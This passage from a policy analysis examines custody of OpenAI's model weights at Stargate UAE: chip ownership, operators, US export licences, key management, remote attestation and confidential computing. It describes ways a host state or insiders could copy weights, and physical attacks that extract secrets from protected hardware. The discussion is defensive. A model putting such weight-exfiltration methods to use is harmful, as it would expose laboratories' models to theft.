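Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. This is consistent with the May 2025 announcement, because G42 could buy the machines and lease them to the companies that run them. "User" is a looser term than "operator". OpenAI could use chips that Oracle's staff manage, as a cloud customer does, or its own engineers could manage them.

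G42 probably owns the chips, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial and no public purchase contract confirms this. G42 reportedly owns and funds the site, and the US government this year allowed it to buy advanced chips without seeking permission each time, according to Fattah and colleagues. Oracle is the main alternative. A preliminary US–UAE agreement would reserve most of the exported chips for US firms such as Oracle, and Epoch AI writes that "G42 and/or Oracle" could acquire chips under the reported export arrangements.

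The answer could also differ from one building to the next. Chavez expected the 1 GW cluster to hold around 100,000 GB300 chips, but that number fits the first 200 MW better. Humain's B300 order worked out at about 2,300 watts per chip. At the same rate:

200,000,000 watts ÷ 2,300 = about 87,000 chips

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,300 = about 435,000 chips

Most of the cluster's chips would therefore come from later purchases and may not be GB300s. Epoch AI projects that power will grow fivefold and computing capacity eightfold from the first stage to the full cluster, which implies more efficient chips in the later buildings. G42 could own one batch and Oracle another.

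If G42 does own the chips, it has powers that a landlord lacks. It could choose who leases them next and at what price. It could also sell them or use them as security for a loan, within US export rules. When a lease ended, G42 could keep the chips and run its own models on them, which would turn a US-operated hall into a host-operated one without moving any chips across a border.

Owning the equipment would not give G42 a login, an encryption key or a legal right to OpenAI's weights. In a lease, the terms that affect custody are those for repair and return, which would determine whether the owner's technicians may open a running machine, who keeps a failed drive, and whether the operator may erase everything before returning the equipment.

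**Example: the end of a lease**

Suppose G42 leases 1,000 racks to Oracle, which runs OpenAI's models on them. If the lease expires normally, Oracle erases the drives and G42 gets back empty machines. But if G42 accuses Oracle of breaking the lease, and guards keep Oracle's staff out while the machines are still running, G42 physically possesses hardware with the weights in its memory. Oracle could shut down or erase the machines from abroad, but only while it still had a network connection to them.

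As landlord, G42 could organize the same lockout even if Oracle owned every chip. Owning the chips would mainly strengthen G42's legal case for keeping the machines afterwards.

### Oracle, OpenAI and the control plane

Oracle is the most likely operator of the control plane. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the project "pairs Oracle's AI-optimised cloud with nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". Chavez expected OpenAI and other US companies to run the models, software and cloud services. No published statement names a G42 company as the control plane's operator.

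Ellison's phrase is not a commitment that only Oracle's staff will have administrator access. A local company can run a cloud on a US company's software, and "sovereign infrastructure" might describe that arrangement. He also said that every UAE government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. Customers on that scale may want some say in how the cloud works, although they can use it without controlling the machines.

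How Oracle and OpenAI divide the work also affects who can reach the model weights, but neither company has published the split. If Oracle runs the cloud, some of its engineers may be able to reach machines that hold OpenAI's weights. OpenAI could instead manage its own machines and leave Oracle with the equipment and the network.

Microsoft and G42 have an assurance agreement for their shared sites, but little of it is public. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE, which was backed only by a broad partnership between the US and UAE governments. It was still undecided who would govern the site's operations and which country's authorities would check compliance.

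### Whether OpenAI's weights will be on site

A chip cannot run a model without a copy of its weights, or at least of the part it is computing with. The partners promised that the cluster would answer users' queries with little delay, so they evidently intend to store some models there. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the site could provide computing within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

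OpenAI did not name the models or say where it would keep their weights. It promised ChatGPT to everyone in the UAE, but it can provide that from data centers in other countries. OpenAI is not known to have said publicly that it will store its newest weights in Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI's wider program for partner countries suggests that it is willing to place models abroad. When OpenAI (2025) introduced the program, it offered to help build data centers in those countries and to keep investing in the security needed to "deploy, operate and protect" its models. In a separate statement, OpenAI said that its security framework for every deployment covers information security, governance and physical infrastructure. These general commitments don't establish who will hold the keys in Abu Dhabi.

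An agreement of November 2, 2026 is better evidence. *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed with OpenAI and G42 and will be the first energy company to adopt the technology. ADNOC plans to use OpenAI's GPT models first to develop oilfields and to analyze crude oil supply and prices. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, the company said the system would run on "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE". If so, the weights of at least one OpenAI model are or will be on machines in the country.

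The published accounts of the agreement do not name Stargate UAE as the host. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) refers to "G42's UAE-based sovereign AI infrastructure", which could mean the new cluster, an older G42 data center or the Azure machines that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. Custody of the weights would differ greatly among these. On machines that G42 operates, its staff could have administrator access to OpenAI's weights, even if OpenAI and Oracle denied G42 all login access at Stargate UAE.

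The age of the model is also unclear. ADNOC described the system as frontier technology, but Entrepreneur Middle East capitalizes "OpenAI Frontier" as if it were a product name. A product called Frontier could run on an older model, whose theft would harm OpenAI less.

### Tenants for the rest of the campus

OpenAI is the only named user of the first cluster, although IEEE ComSoc reported at the launch that plans beyond the first 200 MW were not final. The other 4 GW of the campus has no publicly confirmed tenant. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm make chips, so they may have been negotiating as suppliers.

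Jasmin told Khaleej Times that Khazna would have almost 700 MW live across the UAE within 12 to 14 months, all of it under lease. That total probably includes the two Stargate buildings, but he did not list the customers. Each new tenant could bring its own operator and access rules, so the arrangements in OpenAI's halls would not necessarily apply in other tenants' halls.

### The four tests at Stargate UAE

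Below, "documented" means the partners have officially announced the point, and "reported" means it comes from interviews, the press or outside analysts.

1. Who can unlock the weights? Unknown. No party has said who will hold the encryption keys or in which country.
2. Who can log in? Documented only in outline. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, which implies administrator access for at least one of them. Whether anyone at G42 will have it too is unknown.
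3. Who can touch the machines? Reported in part. Khazna's team runs the company's data centers, so its staff will probably be in the building. Who may enter the halls and repair the servers is unknown. At 72 chips to a rack, the first 200 MW would give them about 1,200 racks to look after.
4. Who can give orders to those people? Reported. The Straits Times identifies Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan as the man who controls G42, and therefore Khazna. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so an instruction to Khazna's staff could come from their employer and their government at once. OpenAI and Oracle answer to US law, but any employees they send to Abu Dhabi will also be within reach of the UAE's police and courts.

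## Export licenses and agreements that fix who operates the chips

The US government influences who runs data centers in the Gulf by deciding who may receive advanced AI chips there. Unless an exemption applies, a company such as Nvidia needs an export license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which permits it to send the chips to a named user. If BIS approves chips for Microsoft's machines in Abu Dhabi and refuses them to G42, Microsoft will be the operator, whoever owns the building.

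Operators also do some of the enforcement. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes data centers as carrying out compliance checks in exchange for access to controlled chips.

### How a license works

BIS does not normally publish individual licenses, but the general procedure is known:

1. The exporter applies to BIS, and other departments, such as State and Defense, can review the application. The process can take months and often runs late, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.
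2. The application gives the names and addresses of the parties. The "ultimate consignee" receives the chips abroad, and the "end user" puts them to use. Either may be a different company from the one that pays.
3. BIS may attach conditions, for example on security or on which customers may use the chips.
4. The exporter keeps records of the shipment. The conditions may also require reports from the recipient.
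5. US officials may check that the chips are where they should be. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE for work of this kind.
6. BIS can change, suspend or revoke the license.

The conditions on Gulf licenses are not public, but a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) gives an idea of what BIS can require. The recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. These conditions make it harder for outsiders to misuse the chips, but they do not stop the operator's own administrators from copying a model.

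Inspections have a similar limit. An official can count the racks in a data hall fairly easily, but finding out who has administrator access would require reviewing the login records. It is not publicly known whether any Gulf license provides for such a review.

US export controls still apply after the chips are delivered. The regulations treat a change of end user or end use within a country as a "transfer", which may need its own license. An unapproved local firm could need US permission to take over a US company's machines, even if the chips had not moved.

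### From the 2023 controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to many more countries. These included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were on a US list of countries that raised concerns about missile technology. From then on, even a US company needed a license to put these chips in its own data center in either country.

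The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered data centers a faster way to get chips. A validated end user is a foreign site or firm that BIS approves in advance. US companies could then ship to it under a general authorization instead of applying for multiple licenses (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This moved the main review from the shipment to the site, where the risk to weights lies, but it also gave BIS fewer occasions to repeat its review.

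In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions. It also created a control on closed model weights. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), validated end users would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026.

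The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were to apply, that it would not enforce the rule. The earlier controls on exports to the Gulf stayed in place. The Diffusion Rule also remained law, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded a year later. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS rescinded it and closed the validated-end-user program for data centers.

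The administration puts more weight on promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports program, in which groups of companies propose packages of US chips, software, models and security measures for foreign buyers. The government helps with financing and diplomacy, but exporters must still follow the chip controls. A package that includes a US company's cloud will often come with a US operator, though a foreign buyer could ask to run the system itself.

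### The 2025 chip split and the first approvals

In May 2025, Reuters reported preliminary US–UAE terms under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 and possibly 2030. The report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), cited two unnamed sources. The Emirati company G42 would receive 100,000 chips a year, and US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the other 400,000.

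A Bloomberg report, Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), gave the same split and cautioned that the terms could still change. The quantities were very large. At the 2,300 watts per chip used earlier for Humain's order:

500,000 × 2,300 watts = 1.15 GW

One year's imports would therefore have been more than enough to fill the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster.

The reported split leaves some doubt about who would operate the chips. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, they might count toward G42's fifth because it bought them, or toward the US share because US companies use them. It is unclear from the reports which method the governments would have used.

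In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave the two sovereign firms themselves their first approvals under the Trump administration. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, about a third of G42's yearly share under the draft terms. At the same 2,300 watts per chip, each company's purchase would draw about 80 MW, enough to fill about 40 percent of the first two Stargate buildings.

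These approvals let the sovereign firms buy advanced chips, whereas the September 2024 approval was for a facility that Microsoft operated inside a G42 data center. Washington had therefore accepted that the firms might run the chips themselves, up to a limit. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover administrator access or the storage of US models.

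Humain may already be approaching its limit. Most of the roughly 27,000 chips in its current Nvidia plan are Vera Rubins, which are more powerful than the GB300. If BIS counts each as two GB300s, the plan would exceed the limit of 35,000, and Humain would need another approval.

### The 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. The text is public, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the country into a group of close US partners and rewarded it in part for its support in the war with Iran. BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips, except where the ultimate consignee and all end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

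- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, whose approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The agencies' approval has no expiry date, so the host state now has more lasting access to US chips than its leading AI company does.

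Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, which is not on the list.

For a laboratory that might send weights to the UAE, the conditions are thin:

- Operators: the rule restricts who may receive and use the chips, but it does not reserve the control plane or administrator access for US companies.
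- Ownership: G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their approval.
- Location: a license names the site, but the address column for G42 and Core42 is empty. A note suggests that they may receive goods at any of their UAE addresses.
- Remote access: the rule adds no conditions of its own, though general restrictions on prohibited users and uses still apply.
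- Security: the rule sets no standard for guards, networks or encryption at the sites. When other companies apply, BIS will consider their compliance record.
- Quantity: there is no cap on chips, and no one-fifth or four-fifths share.

The conditions attached to the November 2025 approval may still apply to chips that G42 bought under it. Core42 has told the newspaper The National that it is keeping its controls on regulated technology. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate. Core42's controls may protect customers well if it keeps them, but the rule does not require it to.

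The omission of the split matters most for the balance between US-operated and host-operated sites. G42 and the eight US companies can now each buy as many chips as suppliers will sell them. Most of the chips may still go to the US companies, which have the customers and the models. BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework between the two governments, so an unpublished text could preserve the four-fifths share, but the published rule does not enforce it.

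*BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, an analysis by the law firm Akin published on Mondaq, points out that BIS wrote the exemption into the regulations for only one class of chips. For the more powerful class, BIS relied on a statement about how it would enforce the existing requirement, so a change of enforcement policy might have been enough to withdraw the exemption for those chips. The rule of November 2026 also contains an exception for approved users in the UAE, which may give the exemption a firmer legal basis.

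**Example: a lease that ends before or after April 6**

Suppose Oracle runs 1,000 racks in Abu Dhabi that belong to G42, and the lease ends in January 2027. G42 takes over the machines, which changes the end user, but it needs no license because it is still on the approved list. If the lease ends in May instead and G42's approval has expired, the same handover would need US permission. The chip rule doesn't require Oracle to erase a customer's model before either handover, so whether Oracle must do so depends on the lease.

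### Turning G42 into a US company

The ownership condition is a 17-word clause that BIS did not explain. US export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. Incorporating in a US state might be enough, or BIS might expect G42 to sell a majority stake or place its most sensitive business under a separate US-controlled board.

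According to Hindustan Times, people familiar with the talks said Emirati officials had indicated a plan for majority US ownership. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring. She said in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) that the gray area will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. G42 has said only that it already has substantial US ties and will comply with all applicable requirements.

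If G42 became a US company, it would have to answer US demands for data stored in Abu Dhabi, as Microsoft does. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would undermine G42's promise to customers that their data is beyond the reach of US law.

Incorporating G42 in Delaware might change weight custody very little. If the company kept the same staff, logins and buildings, its data centers would become US-operated on paper, but the same people could still copy a model, and the UAE's police could still reach the same employees. A sale that brought in new managers and moved the control plane to the United States would change custody much more.

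### Restrictions on remote customers

Renting out a chip's computing power can have much the same result as exporting the chip. A company in China that cannot import Nvidia's best chips could use them through a data center in another country. BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

It covers data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equal to about 760 of them:

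12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 759

Above that level, new chips for the site need a license. The exporter must also find out how the data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

The July exemption does not override restrictions of this kind, so they should apply to G42's sites too. They can also apply to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, an operator must seek authorization before it starts providing this level of service to restricted customers.

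This is the clearest published limit on how a Gulf operator may use its chips. But it concerns customers, and a customer who rents computing power normally brings their own model or sends queries to someone else's model, so the rule does little to protect a US laboratory's weights from the operator.

### What the rules cover about weights

Only the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* dealt directly with the export of weights. It created a control category, 4E091, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted those whose developers had published the weights. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States, so a laboratory could not necessarily avoid the control by training a model abroad.

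BIS never enforced this control. When it abandoned enforcement of the rule, it did not specifically address the part on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Laboratories remained formally subject to the weights control for about 18 months after that, until BIS removed category 4E091 in November 2026.

| Measure | Effect on who operates the chips | Published terms on weights |
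|---|---|---|
| Gulf chip controls, 2023 | BIS approves recipients by license | None |
| Validated-end-user program for data centers, 2024–2026 | BIS approves a site or firm in advance | None known |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026 (never enforced) | Licenses worldwide, with exemptions | License requirement for the largest closed models |
| Draft US–UAE terms, May 2025 | One fifth of chips for G42, the rest for US companies | None reported |
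| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Each may buy up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Undisclosed |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved users receive chips without a license | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Limits service to Chinese and other restricted companies | Removes the 2025 control |

A US laboratory no longer appears to need a license specifically for its weights before it loads its newest model onto machines in Abu Dhabi. Sanctions and restrictions on particular users can still apply, and the security conditions on a chip license may protect weights indirectly. Otherwise, the laboratory can largely choose which model to load.

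### What revoking a license can achieve

BIS could stop new chip deliveries by revoking a license or letting G42's approval expire. With wider restrictions on the company, it could also cut off spare parts, controlled software updates and technical support from the United States. A host-operated site would be harder to expand, and its existing machines would gradually become less reliable and fall behind newer ones.

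If a company lost its export license, most of its chips would still work the next day, and so would any model stored on them. An approval for 35,000 chips would supply about 486 racks, any one of which could hold a large model. If G42 or Humain had a readable copy of a model, losing its license would not delete that copy.

BIS has so far been cautious about interrupting chips already in use. When it confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies needed licenses wherever they were located, it did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing their existing chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule is stricter, giving data centers that already serve restricted customers above the threshold 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.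 Those that don't "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the stated penalty is still the loss of later shipments.

That threat should matter a lot to Abu Dhabi at present, because most of the planned campus is unbuilt and so nearly all its chips have yet to arrive. The threat would weaken if the UAE completed the campus or found another supplier. Carrying it out would also harm US interests. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion in US investment and is a major investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

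The prospect of losing future chips also deters open seizure better than it deters secret copying. The US government would know at once if police took over a data hall, but it could not punish a theft that nobody had noticed.

### Gradual expansion

CSET has argued that a series of small expansions can take a licensed site well beyond what the government originally reviewed. Each request may look reasonable compared with what is already there, and it becomes harder to refuse once the buildings and customers are in place.

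**Example: six equal batches**

Suppose BIS reviews a site for 35,000 chips, or about 80 MW, and later approves five more batches of the same size. The sixth batch adds only 20 percent to the site, but it brings the total to 210,000 chips and about 480 MW. A security plan that was adequate for the first batch may be much too weak for a site six times as large and a far more attractive target.

The usual argument that licensing prevents this is strong where BIS still approves each batch of chips, as it does for Humain. A license has a maximum quantity, so the operator must apply again for more, and BIS can then review the whole site and tighten the conditions. The argument is much weaker in the UAE, where approved companies no longer need to ask for each batch. The April 2027 deadline provides one fixed opportunity to review G42, but the eight US companies have no such date.

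The risk to weights can rise even when the number of chips stays the same. A laboratory could run an older model at an approved site and replace it with its newest one a year later. The chips, the end user and the address would stay the same, so the change would not normally trigger a new review by BIS.

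## Encryption keys: who can unlock the weights

US export rules largely let the laboratory choose which model to send abroad, so the laboratory also has to protect it, mainly with encryption. Encryption protects stored files even when other companies' staff can physically handle the disks. But to run the model, the machines abroad have to receive either the key or the decrypted weights, so anyone who can approve that release can unlock the weights.

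### Data keys and master keys

A laboratory would normally encrypt the weight files with a data key, a random number that is usually 256 bits long. It would then encrypt the data key with a master key, a step called key wrapping. The laboratory can send the wrapped data key with the files, since nobody can read it without the master key.

The master key normally stays inside a hardware security module. An authorized user sends the module an encrypted data key, and the module decrypts it and returns it. Someone who steals the module should therefore get nothing, but anyone with the right credentials can obtain the data key. Custody therefore depends more on who can give the module instructions than on whose building it is in.

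A laboratory can replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights, but this doesn't help if a data key has leaked. The leaked key still opens every file encrypted with it, including copies stolen earlier. If each site has its own data key, a leaked key opens only the files sent to that site.

Keys are also small enough to slip past a limit on outgoing data. At the one megabit per second that would hold up 1 TB of weights for about three months, a key takes about a quarter of a millisecond:

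256 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 0.000256 seconds

A thief who recorded the encrypted files on their way to the Gulf would need only the key.

### From the laboratory to the chip

The table follows one set of weights from a US laboratory to a chip abroad.

| Stage | Where the key is | Who can release it | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the laboratory | Data key in the laboratory's systems, master key in its module | Laboratory staff with authority over the module | Readable weights, if the thief reaches an unencrypted copy |
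| In transit | Wrapped data key with the files or sent separately | Whoever controls the master key | Unreadable files, which a later key leak would open |
| In storage abroad | Wrapped data key beside the files, master key wherever the laboratory placed it | Whoever controls the master key | Unreadable files |
| Loading | Data key in the machine's memory | Whoever controls the master key, usually through an automatic check of the machine | The data key, and with it the weights |
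| Running | The chips no longer need it | Nobody has to | Readable weights, if the thief can get at chip memory |

Encrypting weights for export does not protect the copies kept domestically. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because many teams work on it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it.

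For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues propose using two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They are unsure whether even this would secure a long-distance connection against a leading state. In their draft, a courier would carry encrypted drives holding any files too large for the restricted outside line. The drives would be unreadable in transit as long as the key went by another route.

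The weights are most exposed when they are being loaded onto the AI chips. According to *CloakLM*, the host computer in an ordinary AI server holds the weights in its main memory and copies them to the chips over an unencrypted connection when the service starts. Anyone with enough access to the host computer could read them there. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, which would store its keys in a separate element that the host computer cannot reach.

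When a laboratory leaves a site, it can destroy the data key instead of tracking down every disk. The stored files then stay permanently unreadable. Destroying the key has no effect on a copy that somebody made while the model was running.

### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

A laboratory in California cannot see which machine in Abu Dhabi is asking for a key. It can require the machine to prove what software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation:

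1. As the machine starts, its hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The laboratory's key server sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the number, using a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The AI chip supplies a similar report.
4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
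5. If everything matches, the server sends the data key in a form that only this machine can open.

This check protects the key from an operator who secretly changes the software, but the approved software may itself be unsafe. If it includes a login that lets an administrator copy memory, the machine will still pass the check and receive the key.

*PAL*M* (2026), which builds on attestation for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chip, assumes an attacker who controls the host computer but excludes physical attacks, such as swapping one AI chip for another. An attestation report also doesn't normally establish where a machine is, which matters if someone could move it out of a guarded hall. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to establish which data center a protected machine is running in.

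### Four places for the master key

No Gulf operator appears to have published where it keeps the master keys for a US laboratory's weights. The main options for storing these keys differ in how well they protect the weights when something goes wrong.

| Master key | The link to the US fails | The host orders release | The operator's staff collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States, with the laboratory | Running models continue, but machines that restart cannot reload the weights | Nobody at the site can comply; the state can still put pressure on the laboratory's local business | They cannot release the key, but they may attack a running machine |
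| In the host country, in a US-run module | Restarts continue if local staff or systems can approve a release | Local staff can comply if they have the module's credentials | Staff with credentials can unlock the weights |
| With the local operator | No effect on the keys | The operator can comply | They can unlock the weights, perhaps without the laboratory noticing |
| Split between the laboratory and the operator | Same as with the key in the United States | The host gets only the operator's part | They need an accomplice at the laboratory |

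**The laboratory can hold the keys.** This leaves the host with the least to demand, because a site manager cannot hand over a key that is in another country. But the site then depends on a key server thousands of miles away. If that server fails, any machine in the Gulf that restarts will stay down, even if nothing is wrong with it.

Cloud companies commonly run their key services inside each region, so that one region can keep working when others fail. The keys for a model stored in a US company's Saudi region are therefore probably managed there too, unless the laboratory arranges something else. Their security depends largely on who can approve their release. If three of five officers must agree, the rule offers little protection from the state when all five live in Riyadh, but local staff can't meet it by themselves when only two live there.

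The host could also seize the module. A good module erases its keys when someone tries to open it, but Gekker and colleagues point out that the current US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind.

**The local operator can hold the keys.** A sovereign firm has good reason to hold the keys to its own models. A US laboratory that lets the operator hold the keys is trusting it with a readable copy of the weights. The logs that would reveal misuse may also be on the operator's machines. The operator could face penalties for a breach under contracts and license conditions, but encryption would no longer prevent the breach.

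**Split between two parties.** The laboratory can cut a key K into two parts. It picks a random part A of the same length and calculates B = K ⊕ A, where the symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. With a four-bit key:

K = 1011, A = 0110, so B = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Combining A and B in the same way gives K again. One part alone is consistent with every possible key, so its holder learns nothing about K from it. The parts must still be combined on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could take the whole key. A split therefore works best when the parts are combined only inside a machine that has passed attestation or inside a security module.

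Splitting the key also gives each party a veto. If G42 held one part, it could stop a US laboratory's machines from reloading a model by withholding that part. This adds little to the power of a host that can already cut the electricity, but it means that a split key protects better against copying than against interruption.

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. If both work in the same office, this would stop a single dishonest employee but not a government that can summon them both, so the laboratory needs at least one approver outside the country.

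**Example: a month without a connection**

Suppose a site has 1,400 racks, the laboratory holds the master key in the United States, and 1 percent of the working racks restart each day for repairs or updates. The outside line then fails for 30 days. Racks that restart cannot reload the model:

1,400 × 0.99³⁰ = about 1,036 racks still running

About a quarter of the site has stopped after a month. The rest could still run the model for whoever controls the hall.

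Withholding a key is therefore a slow way to stop a model that is already loaded. The laboratory could install software that erases the weights unless it receives a renewal every hour. This would be much faster, but a two-hour cable fault would shut down the whole site. The erasure would also work only if nobody had tampered with the software.

### Customer-managed keys

Cloud companies sell a feature called customer-managed keys, which government customers often want. The customer controls the master key for its stored data and can withdraw the cloud company's permission to use that key. In stricter versions, the customer keeps the key in its own module outside the cloud.

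The customer is usually the organization that uses the model. Its encryption key protects its documents, databases and saved conversations from the cloud company's staff, and may stop the company from handing over readable files when a foreign court asks for them. The model's weights are not the customer's data, and the laboratory or the cloud company encrypts them under other keys.

**Example: a ministry with its own keys**

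Suppose a Saudi ministry uses a US laboratory's model in an American company's Riyadh data center and keeps the master key for its stored files in its own building. If the ministry withdraws the key, the cloud company can no longer open those files. The model continues to serve other customers because its weights don't depend on that key. For the same reason, the key wouldn't keep the weights from Saudi police who entered the data center.

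A promise that "the customer holds the keys" may thus be true without showing who has custody of the weights. If the customer is a sovereign firm that also hosts the model, its keys might unlock the weights as well. This possibility arises most directly in clouds that a local partner runs on US technology.

The feature does protect weights when the laboratory is the cloud customer, as OpenAI might be on Oracle's machines. The laboratory can then hold the master key for its stored weight files. But it must let the cloud's machines decrypt those files each time the model loads, so the key protects weights on stolen disks better than weights on running servers.

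### Weights in use

Under every key arrangement, a chip can compute only with decrypted weights, because it multiplies the user's input by them as ordinary numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are still far too slow for a leading model. A chip that encrypted its memory would also have to hold the key. The weights are therefore always either readable or recoverable somewhere in a running machine.

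Confidential computing reduces the number of places and people with access to the unencrypted weights. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operator's software. Combined with attestation, it should let a laboratory use hardware it doesn't own without exposing the weights to the operator's administrators. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among security priorities, and the paper reports joint work on such systems by Microsoft and OpenAI and by Amazon and Anthropic. Sources disagree on whether Nvidia's system encrypts the weights in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that it does. According to *CloakLM*, the system encrypts the connections but only controls access to that memory, where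 the weights remain unencrypted. *CloakLM* is probably right, since Asad and Grunseid did not examine security and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's design does not try to stop an attacker who opens the chip package to probe its memory.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two published attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers with physical access to the inside of a server extracted secrets from protected environments. Both exploited the way current processors encrypt main memory, and a full fix needs new hardware. A thief who extracted a machine's signing key might forge its attestation and get the laboratory's own key server to send out the data key. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack in this way. That is much more reassuring for a data center in Virginia, where the cloud company hires the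 guards, than for one where the guards work for the landlord or the state can send them away.

Attackers who get into the data hall still have to work on a running machine without triggering an alarm, and a thief may get only one chance. A state that has taken over the building has more time and more specialists.

### What stronger protection costs

Laboratories could use confidential computing now, and the performance loss it causes appears to be falling. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With it, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5 percent of its output on four chips and about 3 percent on eight. The loss was 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings, and 10 to 13 percent in training.

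On a site with 1,400 racks, a 3 percent loss is equal to 42 racks and a 35 percent loss to 490. A poorly configured system could thus persuade an operator to switch the protection off. Loading should not be a major obstacle. The researchers measured about 10 GB per second of encrypted traffic into each chip, so eight chips could take in 1 TB in 12.5 seconds:

1,000 GB ÷ (8 × 10 GB per second) = 12.5 seconds

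Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They tested only one server, and the slowdown grows with the traffic between chips, so a model spread over many servers could slow down more. *CloakLM* cites earlier studies that found delays of about 10 to 20 percent and argues that these delays are why most services still run without confidential computing.

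**Hiding the weights in memory**

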